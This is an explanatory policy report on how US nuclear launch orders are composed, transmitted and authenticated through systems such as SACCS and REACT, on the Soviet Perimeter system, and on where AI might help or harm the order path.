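# Automated emergency action messages and secure order transmission in nuclear systems: what AI adds and what it risks

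## How a nuclear launch order is made, sent and checked

An emergency action message (EAM) is a short, preformatted, coded message that carries orders, including the order to launch, to the nuclear forces of the United States. Those forces are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, ballistic missile submarines, and bombers. The message travels through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, equipment and procedures through which a head of government receives warning of an attack, decides what to do and directs nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It also cites the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $154 billion for operating and modernising them from 2025 through 2034.

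Computers have helped to carry launch orders since the 1960s, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs the nuclear forces and oversees the NC3 enterprise, now intends to use artificial intelligence as well. Whether AI helps or harms depends on the step where it is used. The relevant steps here are those in the order path, from the leader's decision to the crew's launch. Warning sensors and advice to a president in a crisis come before the order and are discussed only where they affect that path.

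Much of the order path is secret, and the public record has become less detailed in places. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) notes that older editions of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters described in more detail how EAMs reach the forces than the current one does.

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule of "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper and finds that it rests largely on policy tradition. The Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in 2024. The only order for nuclear attack that any country has carried out was a written directive that General Thomas Handy sent to General Carl Spaatz in late July 1945. Under it, Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on one of four named Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed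 after about 3 August, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. The directive cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff but did not mention the president, and it left Spaatz some choice of day and target. With an emergency action message (EAM), by contrast, the decision belongs to one person, the attack is usually one that planners have prepared, and the crew must check a code before acting.

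### The always/never requirement

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a two-part standard for the whole system. Positive control, as specialists call it, requires that the forces always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions. Negative control requires that no weapon ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy concede that the two requirements are in tension.

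The president's code card is meant to stop an impostor from giving a launch order, which serves the "never" half, but a president without the card can't give one by the ordinary procedure either. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, and that after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card. The FBI later found it in a hospital bin.

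Measures that serve "always", the requirement that valid orders be carried out, also make it harder to guard against a wrongful launch. According to Hays, if an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. This makes it much harder to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership. It also means that a valid order could come from a different person and transmitter, under conditions that outsiders cannot examine and that are hard to reconcile with the doctrine of sole authority. Hays also warns that layers of fail-safes, authentication steps and automated signals can make a mistaken launch more likely when crews are under stress.

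### Warning, conference and decision

Engineers built the system for a scenario that begins with missiles in flight. According to *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019), infrared satellites detect the heat of the engines within minutes of launch, and radars pick up the missiles 10 to 20 minutes after launch. The United States uses two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles so that a fault in one does not by itself look like an attack. Officers then hold a series of conferences. The first assesses the warning data, a missile attack conference brings in the president and considers possible responses, and the last oversees the transmission of orders. During the Cold War, one command ran the sensors and another ran the bombers and missiles, a separation that Hays presents as a guard against automatic launch. In the American system, a person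 with authority must give the order after a warning.

Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to a separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. After allowing for assessment and the mechanical steps of launching, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. That limit applies only if the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. The president can also wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive, or order the first use of nuclear weapons with no attack under way. Arguments for AI based on saving seconds therefore apply only to launching before impact, though the equipment was designed around that scenario.

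A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared attack plans. The president can choose one of these plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to prepare another. To give the order, the president proves his identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes unique to him. The codes are reportedly printed on the card described above, which officials call the "biscuit".

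This check confirms who is speaking. It doesn't assess whether the decision is wise or the warning sound, and nobody else can veto the order. In a 2021 memorandum that the Congressional Research Service describes, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the chairman would join a conference to authenticate the order and ensure that the president was "fully informed", but that he was outside the chain of command. Officers must obey legal orders, and doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* likewise describes a system that prioritizes speed once the president has decided.

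### Writing the message and sending it

The president gives the decision to an intermediary, not directly to the crews. According to Harvey, the first recipient could, depending on circumstances, be the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the commander of STRATCOM, the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, or the senior officer aboard an E-6B command aircraft. The recipient or their staff then relays the decision to the forces as an EAM.

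Public accounts differ slightly on who writes the emergency action message (EAM). Hays says the Pentagon centre formats, authenticates and generates it in coordination with STRATCOM, while Cortino and Murphy say STRATCOM's operations centre in Omaha provides EAMs to silos, bombers and submarines. These accounts can both be true, because a system that must survive the loss of the Pentagon needs more than one place that can issue a valid message.

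The exact wording and layout of a current launch message are not public, but why it is short is fairly clear. Harvey compares the president's Cold War decision to a multiple-choice test about which major attack option to execute, and notes that such a system needed only modest bandwidth. If the forces already hold the plans, the message needs to contain only the choice of plan, the time to carry it out and proof of the message's origin, though this list is inferred from the design and not taken from a published format. A short message also suits the slowest radio links, which can carry very little text.

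The command centre sends the same message by several routes at once:

- Very low frequency radio penetrates seawater, so a submarine can receive an order without surfacing and giving away its position. The E-6B aircraft transmits on this band through long trailing wire antennas.
- Satellites of the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) constellation, which resist jamming, carry EAMs to terminals around the world.
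- Other radio bands link command posts with aircraft and missile fields.
- Land lines and cables connect the fixed sites. They include SACCS, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, a computer network that the next section describes.

Submarines depend on receiving a message more than the other forces do. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case all communication ends. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar, so as far as the public record shows, an American submarine that receives no message has no order.

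According to Harvey, the design rule is to have at least two survivable and physically distinct links between the president and the forces, carrying traffic both ways where possible. The links protect the "always" half only if they fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables several links at once, would remove that protection. Some of the links also carry other traffic that could attract an attack. Hays points out that the AEHF satellites serve mostly conventional forces, and Harvey observes that an enemy who attacked one to disrupt a conventional battle would also degrade nuclear communications.

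Two-way links also let bombers receive a recall on their way to a target, so an error in a message to a bomber wing may leave hours for correction. The same error in a message to a missile crew may leave no time, because nobody can recall or disable an ICBM after launch.

### Checking the message and launching

A crew that receives an EAM must establish that it is authentic, meaning that it comes from an authorised source and nobody has altered it. This check guards against spoofing, in which someone passes off a false message as genuine. According to Hays, the crews rely on sealed authenticators, which the military distributes in advance and which contain codes valid for a limited time. The codes are a shared secret, so if the code in the message matches the one in the sealed packet, the sender presumably had access to the same set. The crew cannot tell from a match why the sender used the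 codes, so a mistaken order from a legitimate command post would pass. The section on forged orders discusses how much protection a code can give mathematically.

Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must independently confirm and act before a critical step goes ahead. Split knowledge adds a second barrier, because no one person has enough information to arm or launch a weapon alone. Hays describes ICBM crews as validating messages through dual-key systems and cross-checks, after which the two crew members act together to launch. The public descriptions are brief and cover submarines and bombers, whose crews work to different timetables, in less detail. In all of them, people must read the message, agree that it is valid and act before anything is launched.

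A crew usually launches the missiles in its own charge, but the E-6B aircraft is a partial exception. If the control centres on the ground can no longer send launch commands to ICBMs, people still do so, by radio from the aircraft's airborne launch control system. The E-6B now also relays messages to submarines. Its planned successor for that task, the E-130J, will only relay messages, and the Air Force has begun a separate programme for the other missions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

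Most American nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic device built into the warhead or its delivery system that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The Kennedy administration issued a memorandum on such links for weapons in NATO in June 1962, and Hays counts their deployment among the reforms that the Cuban missile crisis prompted or accelerated later that year. Authenticators let a crew check whether an order is genuine, while the link stops a crew, or a thief, from using the weapon without one. Details of the modern devices are secret, but Hays reports the belief that senior commanders hold the codes closely and release them as part of the authenticated order. If so, the "always" half depends on the unlocking code arriving with the rest of the order. Hays adds that designers meant these links to slow the process down and leave time for a last human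 check, a purpose that conflicts with software designed for speed.

### Automation, machine learning and language models

People apply the term "AI" to kinds of software that fail in quite different ways. The oldest kind in nuclear systems is fixed-rule automation, which follows steps a programmer set in advance, such as rejecting any message of the wrong length. Some authors count this as AI and others do not. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) includes it, and reports that missile-warning systems use rule-based software to identify launches and that human operators then validate the result. The paper calls such systems deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and notes that nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify.

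Machine learning is software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. For example, a program trained on many past failures of a radio link may learn to predict the next one. Deep learning is the branch that uses neural networks with many layers, and it has done best at recognising complex patterns in images, sound and text. Machine learning differs from rule-based software in that nobody wrote down the rule that connects input to output. A trained network can still be deterministic, returning the same output for the same input every time, if its settings are fixed and it has no random element. An engineer can read a short rule-based program line by line and reason about every case it covers, but mostly has to check a large network by testing examples, which may not cover a rare input.

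A large language model is a deep-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to draft, summarise, translate and answer questions. It accepts almost any wording, which makes it useful in an office. That flexibility is a drawback in a procedure that permits only a few exact forms, because the model can produce fluent, well-formed text that is wrong. Many models also choose each word partly at random, so the same request may give different answers.

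Most AI in NC3 so far is narrow, meaning that it does one bounded task, according to Mishra and Reiner. Their examples include monitoring, predictive maintenance, translation and operator training. They also cite Pathfinder, a warning tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors for the North American air defence command. They do not claim that their list is complete, but it includes no software that authenticates or executes a launch order.

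### Four jobs for software in the order path

Software could do four jobs between the president's decision and a launch: draft or format the message, route it, judge whether it is genuine, and act on it. The jobs differ in how much harm an error would do and in which half of the always/never requirement it would violate.

Drafting turns the president's decision into a message. A fixed-rule template can reject an entry that matches no existing plan, which removes some typing errors at little risk. A language model could also convert the president's spoken words into the required format. Its worst error would be a message that looks correct but orders the wrong attack. The command post would authenticate that message, the codes would match, and every later check would pass it. A person therefore has to compare the message with what the president said before it is sent.

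Routing means choosing the links, noticing which have failed and resending the message by another route. Software that learns from data could plausibly do this better than fixed rules, because jamming, damage and atmospheric disturbance can combine in ways that no programmer anticipated. Hays expects the satellites that will replace AEHF to provide a basis for communications that adapt to threats and for automatic detection of anomalies. A routing error mostly threatens the "always" requirement, because the message arrives late or not at all. It should not be able to create a valid order if designers deny the routing software access to the codes and ensure that the crew's check catches any alteration.

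The third job is judging whether a message is genuine, where a mistake could mean accepting a false order or rejecting a real one. Comparing two codes is a task for fixed rules, and the answer is yes or no. A learned system would instead estimate how likely a message is to be genuine from its timing, its route or its resemblance to past traffic, and someone would have to set a threshold for accepting it. A stricter threshold would reject more false orders but also more real ones. No American missile crew has ever received a real order to fire in war, so a system could learn only from exercises, tests and invented cases. Hays thinks better verification tools might strengthen both positive and negative control, but he also warns that an adversary might corrupt or mislead the software. A more cautious use would let the learned system raise an alarm about a message that has already passed the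 code check, but never approve one that has failed it. A false alarm could still delay a real order. In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress included the validation of communications from command authorities among the safeguards that AI should not compromise.

Acting on the message covers unlocking, arming and launching. The two-person rule reserves the critical steps for people, who can still stop an error made in any of the earlier jobs. If software acted on a valid message by itself, a drafting mistake or a stolen code would lead straight to a launch. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also weaken this safeguard even if the rules stay the same. Suppose one program decodes the message, marks it as valid and shows the result to both members of a crew. The rule still requires two people to act, but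 if both trust the same screen, the second person no longer provides an independent check.

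## SACCS and REACT: computers that carry and display launch orders in the United States

Computers have done much of the work of routing and displaying American launch orders for decades. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) carries messages from command centres to missile fields and air bases. A console called REACT, short for Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting, receives those messages in the underground control centres from which crews would launch Minuteman III ICBMs. Both systems already automate this work with fixed rules, which limits how much machine learning could improve it.

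### A network for sending orders in seconds

In 1956 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and later its missiles, saw a need for a better control system. SACCS grew out of the project that followed, 465L, according to *Strategic Automated Command Control System*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page last updated in January 1999. 465L was meant to send, process and display information quickly for forces spread over long distances. The FAS page dates the system's entry into service to 1963, while *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*, a Task & Purpose news article, dates full operation to January 1968. Both dates may be right, since SAC probably installed a network of this size base by base.

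By the mid-1970s the hardware was ageing, and SAC began to replace it with the SAC Digital Network, or SACDIN. According to FAS, the new network arrived in 1988 and cost nearly $1 billion, including a later modification. Its designers emphasized delivering an EAM from end to end within 15 seconds. After accepting SACDIN, the Air Force went back to the name SACCS, which helps explain why some articles date the system to the 1960s and others to the 1970s.

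The network carries more than launch orders. FAS also lists force direction messages, whose content is less clear from public sources, as well as reports on the state of the forces, intelligence, warnings, damage assessments and instructions for changing plans. During the Cold War and after, SACCS distributed messages about the national nuclear war plan to the commands that supplied tankers, transports and reserve aircraft. *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, an Air Force article by Oakes, adds targeting information and non-nuclear emergency messages to the list, and quotes an officer who says that forces in the field use the system daily. Regular use is a safeguard because operators are likely to notice a dead link on an ordinary working day rather than in a crisis.

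In the late 1990s the network had 93 active nodes, and the Air National Guard was due to connect 20 more sites. FAS describes a hierarchy in which two central processors and eight base-level processors serve many terminals, some of them hardened against attack. Traffic can move in both directions at once, so a missile base can report its status while receiving a message.

FAS's description implies that SACCS automated the copying and relaying of messages. Staff at a command post enter a message, the processors pass it down the hierarchy, and the receiving terminals display it. Nobody has to retype it at each stage, which saves time and removes a source of copying errors. The public accounts do not describe SACCS as having any part in deciding on an attack or as replacing the crew's check of the codes, which the previous section explained.

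*Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2019), a U.S. Air Force budget document, lists bombers, reconnaissance aircraft, tankers, other support aircraft and ICBMs as the forces that depend on SACCS. Task & Purpose includes submarines, but the Air Force list is the better guide because the service runs the system and a submerged submarine has to receive its orders by radio.

In the same document the Air Force calls SACCS its "primary non-survivable" means of sending and receiving EAMs, meaning that planners do not expect it to keep working through a nuclear attack. SACCS links fixed sites on the ground, so it matters most before any warhead lands, and the aircraft, satellites and radio links described earlier have to take over afterwards. If those links work, losing SACCS should slow or complicate the delivery of an order but not prevent it. FAS reports that 465L's designers originally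 meant it to survive an attack and that SACDIN was also meant to work during and after one.

### Floppy disks and a late replacement

SACCS became famous for its 8-inch floppy disks after the television programme *60 Minutes* showed them in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then used the system as an example in *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016). Task & Purpose quotes the auditors' findings that SACCS ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer from the 1970s, and that its software was written in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions almost one by one. Replacement parts were hard to find because manufacturers no longer made them.

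The system was cheap to run by military standards. GAO put its cost at $5.6 million in fiscal year 2016 for 175 users. It expected the system to cost about $135 million to operate over its lifetime and to be retired around 2030. The Defense Department told GAO it would update the storage and terminals by the end of fiscal year 2017 and finish a full replacement, at $60 million, in fiscal year 2020.

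Insinna (2019), in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, reported that the Air Force replaced SACCS's floppy disks in June 2019 with what the officer in charge called a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution". This changed only the storage, and the larger replacement was still to come. Officers declined to discuss it with Insinna, and she could not establish whether the Air Force had made the other upgrades promised for 2017.

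The Air Force also began building a data centre for SACCS at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Oakes writes that the IBM computer at the core of the network had run there without interruption for more than 40 years. The new building was to have backup power, stronger physical security and room for upgrades.

The full replacement, SACCS-R, has been delayed repeatedly. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2017), Northrop Grumman held a contract by May 2017 for risk reduction, the stage at which engineers test the main technologies before full development begins. In February 2019 the Air Force planned to finish that stage within months and to have the complete system working by the end of fiscal year 2023. It intended to replace every component of the network with a message system that the Navy already used.

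The programme's plans have since changed. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a commercial summary of the Air Force's budget justification for fiscal year 2026, places SACCS-R either still or once again in the risk-reduction stage, with deliveries in increments through fiscal year 2030. The plan is now to move the network to Internet Protocol (IP), the standard method that modern networks use to address and deliver data. SACCS-R will also connect to Sentinel, the missile that is to replace Minuteman III. This secondary source gives no reason for the delay, but a change of architecture would plausibly require engineers to repeat earlier tests.

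HigherGov's figures for the budget line that includes SACCS-R total about $150 million in research and development from fiscal year 2016 through 2024. The Department of the Air Force's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (April 2026) shows $13.3 million for 2025, $13.4 million for 2026 and a request for $44.4 million for 2027. The line can also pay for other nuclear communication systems, so these figures don't show the cost of SACCS-R alone. Still, the 2027 request is more than three times the 2026 amount, which suggests that the most expensive part of the work lies ahead.

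In the meantime, the Air Force has to keep the old equipment running. For fiscal year 2026, it asked for $82.9 million under a separate purchasing line that covers many command systems. According to HigherGov's *Strategic Command And Control*, that line funds spare and repair parts for communication systems such as SACCS, as well as dealing with parts that manufacturers no longer make.

### Whether an old, isolated computer is safer

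Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron at Offutt that maintains SACCS, argued to Insinna that the system's age made it secure: "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." The Defense Department made a similar argument in 2016, when it defended the floppy disks on the ground that old technology isolates the system (FedTech, 2016). The Washington Times (2019) went further and wrote that SACCS "is considered unhackable" because it predates the internet.

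This is partly right. An IP address is the number other computers use to send data to a machine on an internet-style network. If a computer has no such address and no internet connection, an attacker in another country can't find it by scanning or send it a malicious file directly. Most malware also targets modern operating systems and would not run on an IBM Series/1, and few people outside the maintenance squadron know the machine well enough to write malware that would. Isolation therefore stops the easiest and most common attacks, including those not aimed at the military.

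A computer without an IP address can still be connected to other computers. Computers exchanged data by other methods long before IP became standard, and SACCS is a network built to carry messages between sites. In the late 1990s, FAS counted six links from SACCS to outside systems, including a weather centre, a satellite network and AUTODIN, then the Defense Department's general message service. There is no public information on which of these links remain or what protects them.

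An insider with legitimate access can misuse a computer of any age without needing a network. The defences against this are vetting, supervision and rules that no one works alone. Software maintenance is another route that doesn't need a network. Insinna found that young Air Force programmers constantly revise the SACCS software, and that most of them work on programs and displays for users such as missile crews. Much of the code is therefore newer than the old hardware it runs on. Because a deliberate or accidental error in a new version would arrive through an approved channel, the software's safety depends on how carefully the Air Force reviews and tests each change.

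The supply of parts is harder to judge. When the original maker has stopped production, a buyer may have to buy from dealers in old stock, and a component's history becomes difficult to check. But the Air Force repairs many SACCS parts itself, which reduces the need to buy and keeps the circuit boards with people who know them. Insinna reports no compromise by any of these routes, though the Air Force would have good reason to keep one secret. Rossi's claim is defensible if it means only that an attacker on the internet can't reach SACCS directly.

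GAO has taken a less favourable view of old computers in general, warning in a 2019 review of federal systems that they can cost more to maintain, face greater cybersecurity risks and serve their purpose less well. The cybersecurity warning probably applies less to SACCS than to an old tax or benefits database that thousands of office computers can reach, but the maintenance warning applies fully. Technicians at Offutt told Insinna that they could spend hours at a microscope replacing a copper wire in a circuit board, whereas in a modern machine they would usually replace the whole board. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because airmen would need years of training to match them.

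The Air Force went further in its 2019 budget document and wrote that some SACCS equipment was beyond repair. It warned that the shortage could keep Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and ICBMs, from meeting the Joint Chiefs' standards for nuclear communications. This threatens the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Isolation mainly supports the "never" half by making it harder for an outsider to tamper with an order, but it can't keep a worn-out circuit working. Hardware faults have interrupted missile communications before, as in the 2010 outage described later.

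In 2016, Werner Dahm, who chaired the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, said the Air Force must be able to certify both that an adversary can't take control of a weapon and that the weapon will work when needed, according to the Washington Times. A system's age alone doesn't prove either. An old system has a long operating record, which a new one lacks, but that record covers daily traffic and exercises, not a determined attack in wartime.

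The argument that isolation protects the system will weaken once SACCS-R moves to IP. HigherGov describes connections through Air Force and Defense Department networks, and using IP does not put a network on the public internet. The Air Force expects the change to improve security, which is plausible because modern equipment can support stronger monitoring and faster repair of known flaws. But modern equipment also needs constant defence. Rossi himself told Oakes that it would be "dangerous to assume" that his squadron could run commercial-based systems the way it ran the old one, and the plans include a centre to watch the network for attacks.

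### REACT: message and missile on one console

SACCS delivers a message to a launch control centre, where the crew must read it and carry it out if it is a valid order. Minuteman crews once did this using 1960s electromechanical equipment and teletype printouts. *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a website about the Minuteman missile, calls the printouts notoriously smudged and unreadable. That was a serious weakness because the procedure depends on matching codes exactly. A crew that couldn't make out a character might have to wait for the message again or risk guessing wrong.

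Development of REACT began in the 1980s. The Minuteman site gives the cost as $632 million, while FAS's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* gives $650 million. FAS also lists a September 1996 magazine article titled "REACT Modifications Complete", which suggests that the Air Force had finished installing the consoles by then.

The console joins two pieces of equipment. The communications side receives messages from SACCS, two satellite systems and a low-frequency radio system built to survive an attack. It processes EAMs and passes instructions to the weapon side, which controls the missiles' functions. If SACCS fails, the crew can still receive the same order at the console by radio or satellite.

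FAS does not specify what a crew member must confirm or type between the two sides, but the design suggests that REACT took over some of the copying that crews once did between a printed message and the missile controls. This removes one kind of human error but also a chance to notice mistakes. A person entering a printed instruction by hand may stop at something odd, while software checks only what it was programmed to check. Bringing all the links together on one console also creates a possible common-cause failure, because a fault in the shared message processor could affect messages from every link. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the Air Force has provided a separate way to read those messages.

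REACT was expected to save the most time on retargeting. Each missile must store data for its target, and crews previously changed that data through a system called the Command Data Buffer. According to FAS, tasks that took 30 or 40 minutes with the old system would take a few minutes with REACT. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a history of the console, adds that crews could retarget single missiles or the whole force and that the console eased their workload.

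The FAS figures look like a programme goal rather than a measurement, because the page describes what REACT "will" do. It also doesn't specify how many missiles the times refer to. Lieutenant Colonel Lee Payne of the 341st Missile Wing supports the general claim in *The Minuteman III legacy*, writing that the console and the missile together significantly shortened retargeting and launch.

One reason for wanting the extra speed was the Soviet Union's SS-24 and SS-25 missiles, which could move by rail or road and might be gone before a slow system could load their new positions. Fast retargeting helps against a mobile missile only if someone has found it, which the console does not help to do. AI may have more to offer there, as the section on targeting discusses. The extra speed also matters during an incoming attack. Retargeting that took 30 or 40 minutes would use up the whole flight time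 of a missile from Russia, while retargeting in a few minutes could in principle be finished before the missile arrived.

REACT did not reduce the number of people needed for a launch. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* notes that it is faster than older systems but still takes two people to operate, and that one person alone cannot launch a missile. The designers sped up other parts of the work, but both crew members still have to read the message, agree that it is valid and act together.

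### What is left for machine learning

None of the public accounts of SACCS or REACT mentions machine learning. The software's exact rules are secret, but assembly code on a 1970s computer almost certainly follows fixed rules. Such automation has been enough to send an order across the country and display it to a crew.

Machine learning could save little time in sending a message. If SACCS meets its 15-second delivery goal, eliminating that delay would give a president with ten minutes to decide only 15 more seconds. The steps that take minutes happen before the message is created.

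A learned system also would not improve on exact copying. A network carrying an EAM has to deliver every character as the sender wrote it, and fixed rules can test for that directly. A language model that rephrased or "corrected" a message would do harm even if the result made better sense.

Machine learning might help more with maintenance. Some technicians at Offutt can tell what is wrong with a part from its fault code, a skill that is valuable because it takes so long to acquire. A program trained on years of repair records might learn to do the same, or to predict which part will fail next. But SACCS has a small number of unusual machines, so there may be too few failures to learn from, and records of the old hardware will be of little use for the new.

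The move to IP could create a different use for AI. Staff at the planned operations centre will have to pick out signs of a cyberattack from a large volume of ordinary traffic, and machine learning is better suited to that than to delivering a fixed message. HigherGov's summaries of the programme mention the centre and other cyber defences but not AI, so this use is possible but not a documented plan.

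Any machine-learning software inside the launch control centre would face a stricter test. An Air Force Global Strike Command instruction on ICBM targeting software applies the Air Force's rules on nuclear safety design and nuclear certification, and refers to separate guidance for testing and deploying the software on REACT's communications side. A neural network would be harder to certify than a fixed program because retraining can change how it behaves on inputs it previously handled correctly, so the Air Force would have to test it again after each round. Designers could separate a program that only monitors the communications network from the software that carries orders.

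## Perimeter: sending the order after the leadership is gone

The Air Force does not expect SACCS to keep working through a nuclear attack, and the aircraft, satellites and radios that would take over still need someone to give the order. An attacker who killed everyone entitled to give it, or cut them off from the forces, might escape retaliation even if most of the other side's missiles survived. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in response, to send launch orders by rocket after an attack had destroyed the political leadership and the General Staff. Western writers usually call the system Dead Hand, but some specialists keep that name for a fully automatic version that Soviet engineers designed. The best evidence is that this version never went into service.

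Nikita Khrushchev spoke in 1959 of rockets that would fire automatically, but the strategy behind Perimeter came later. In the second half of the 1960s, when rival missile designers were promoting different strategies, a government commission recommended that the Soviet Union absorb a first strike and then retaliate (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). That strategy works only if an order can still reach the surviving missiles. The fear of decapitation grew in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe, according to an interview in Daily Kos (2009) about David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that virtually all the Soviet officials whom a Pentagon contractor interviewed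 had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first.

### From alarm to command rocket

Soviet designers built delay into the procedure. According to Podvig, the missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime until the leadership had issued a preliminary command, which opened the channels for the launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference over a dedicated network, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals. Podvig considers it almost certain that a general secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

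The preliminary command did not launch any missiles, so the leaders could issue it on evidence too weak to justify an attack. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, typically the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could then order retaliation or decline to. Podvig thinks they might have treated even a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated.

Perimeter covered the case in which nobody was left to decide. The preliminary command gave at least one reserve command post the right to send a launch order, but only after the post had confirmed the explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Command missiles, based at well-protected sites near groups of ICBMs, would then broadcast the order in flight.

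Podvig writes that the rockets could deliver the command directly to individual silos, bypassing every intermediate level of the chain. An American EAM, by contrast, goes to a crew who check it before they act. If no crew had to act on the command from a Perimeter rocket, the people at the reserve post were the last who could stop a launch.

The Soviet Union tested Perimeter in 1984. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, an article on Hoffman's book, recounts that on 13 November a missile took off from Kapustin Yar, and about forty minutes later an R-36M ICBM left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites monitored the ICBM launch, which seemed unexceptional at the time. Satellites could show that one launch had followed the other but not who or what had given the order, so the test doesn't show whether Perimeter needed a person.

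A false warning alone could not have set Perimeter off. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles were coming from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. If he had passed it on as real and the leaders had issued the preliminary command, the procedure would still have required explosions, which a false warning would not have produced.

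The conditions protect less well against a real explosion that is not part of an attack. If a weapon went off in Moscow by accident while the preliminary command was in force, it might register as a nuclear strike and also silence the leadership. This would be a common-cause failure, because one event would satisfy two tests the designers meant to be separate.

Podvig reports that the designers of the Soviet command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Testing cannot show that a system meets such a target. If the target means one wrongful launch in a million years, engineers would need about three million years of operation without a failure to be 95 percent confident of having met it. They have to argue from the design instead, and the strength of that argument depends on how completely they have identified what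 might go wrong.

### Whether a person had to act

The New York Times published two views of Perimeter in the 1990s. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, called his article "Russia's Doomsday Machine", and Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, called his "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Later accounts also differ in emphasis. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes Hoffman's book, which describes a system that became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, a 2009 *Wired* article, for which Yarynich was a source, describes a person at the end of the chain who decides whether to press a button.

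Some of this disagreement comes from treating the command rockets and their trigger as one thing. People could launch the rockets by hand. Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described the Dead Hand as one of two triggers for them. It would have fired the rockets when sensors registered the light, ground shock, radiation or change in air density from a nuclear attack. The serious dispute is over whether this automatic trigger ever entered service.

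Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles and related systems for more than 30 years, said in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises the conversation from notes. According to Surikov, the director of his institute and the Central Committee secretary for military industry both approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on another general's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". General Andrian Danilevich also said that the Soviets had explored such systems and stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But several other officials in the same set of interviews said that the automatic trigger was in place and that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

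The denials deserve more weight. Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Podvig also relies on Soviet documents from the 1980s, which are better evidence than memories of that decade. They record a proposal to switch on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and to notify the adversary, presumably to discourage a decapitating strike. The proposal did not win enough support among the leaders, and Podvig concludes that the system has never operated in this mode. Officials who had heard of an approved design may have assumed that it went into service.

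The operators at the reserve post may not have been free to decide whether to retaliate. Podvig writes that the degree of autonomy they would have had is unknown. If their instructions told them to transmit as soon as every condition held, their task was to check instruments, not to judge whether retaliation made sense. Even so, a crew could notice an absurd reading or refuse to act, while an automatic trigger could do only what its designers had foreseen. IEEE Spectrum repeats *Wired*'s question about what would happen if an earthquake, a reactor meltdown, a power cut and a computer virus coincided. The first two would affect ground motion and radiation, which were among the things Surikov's sensors measured.

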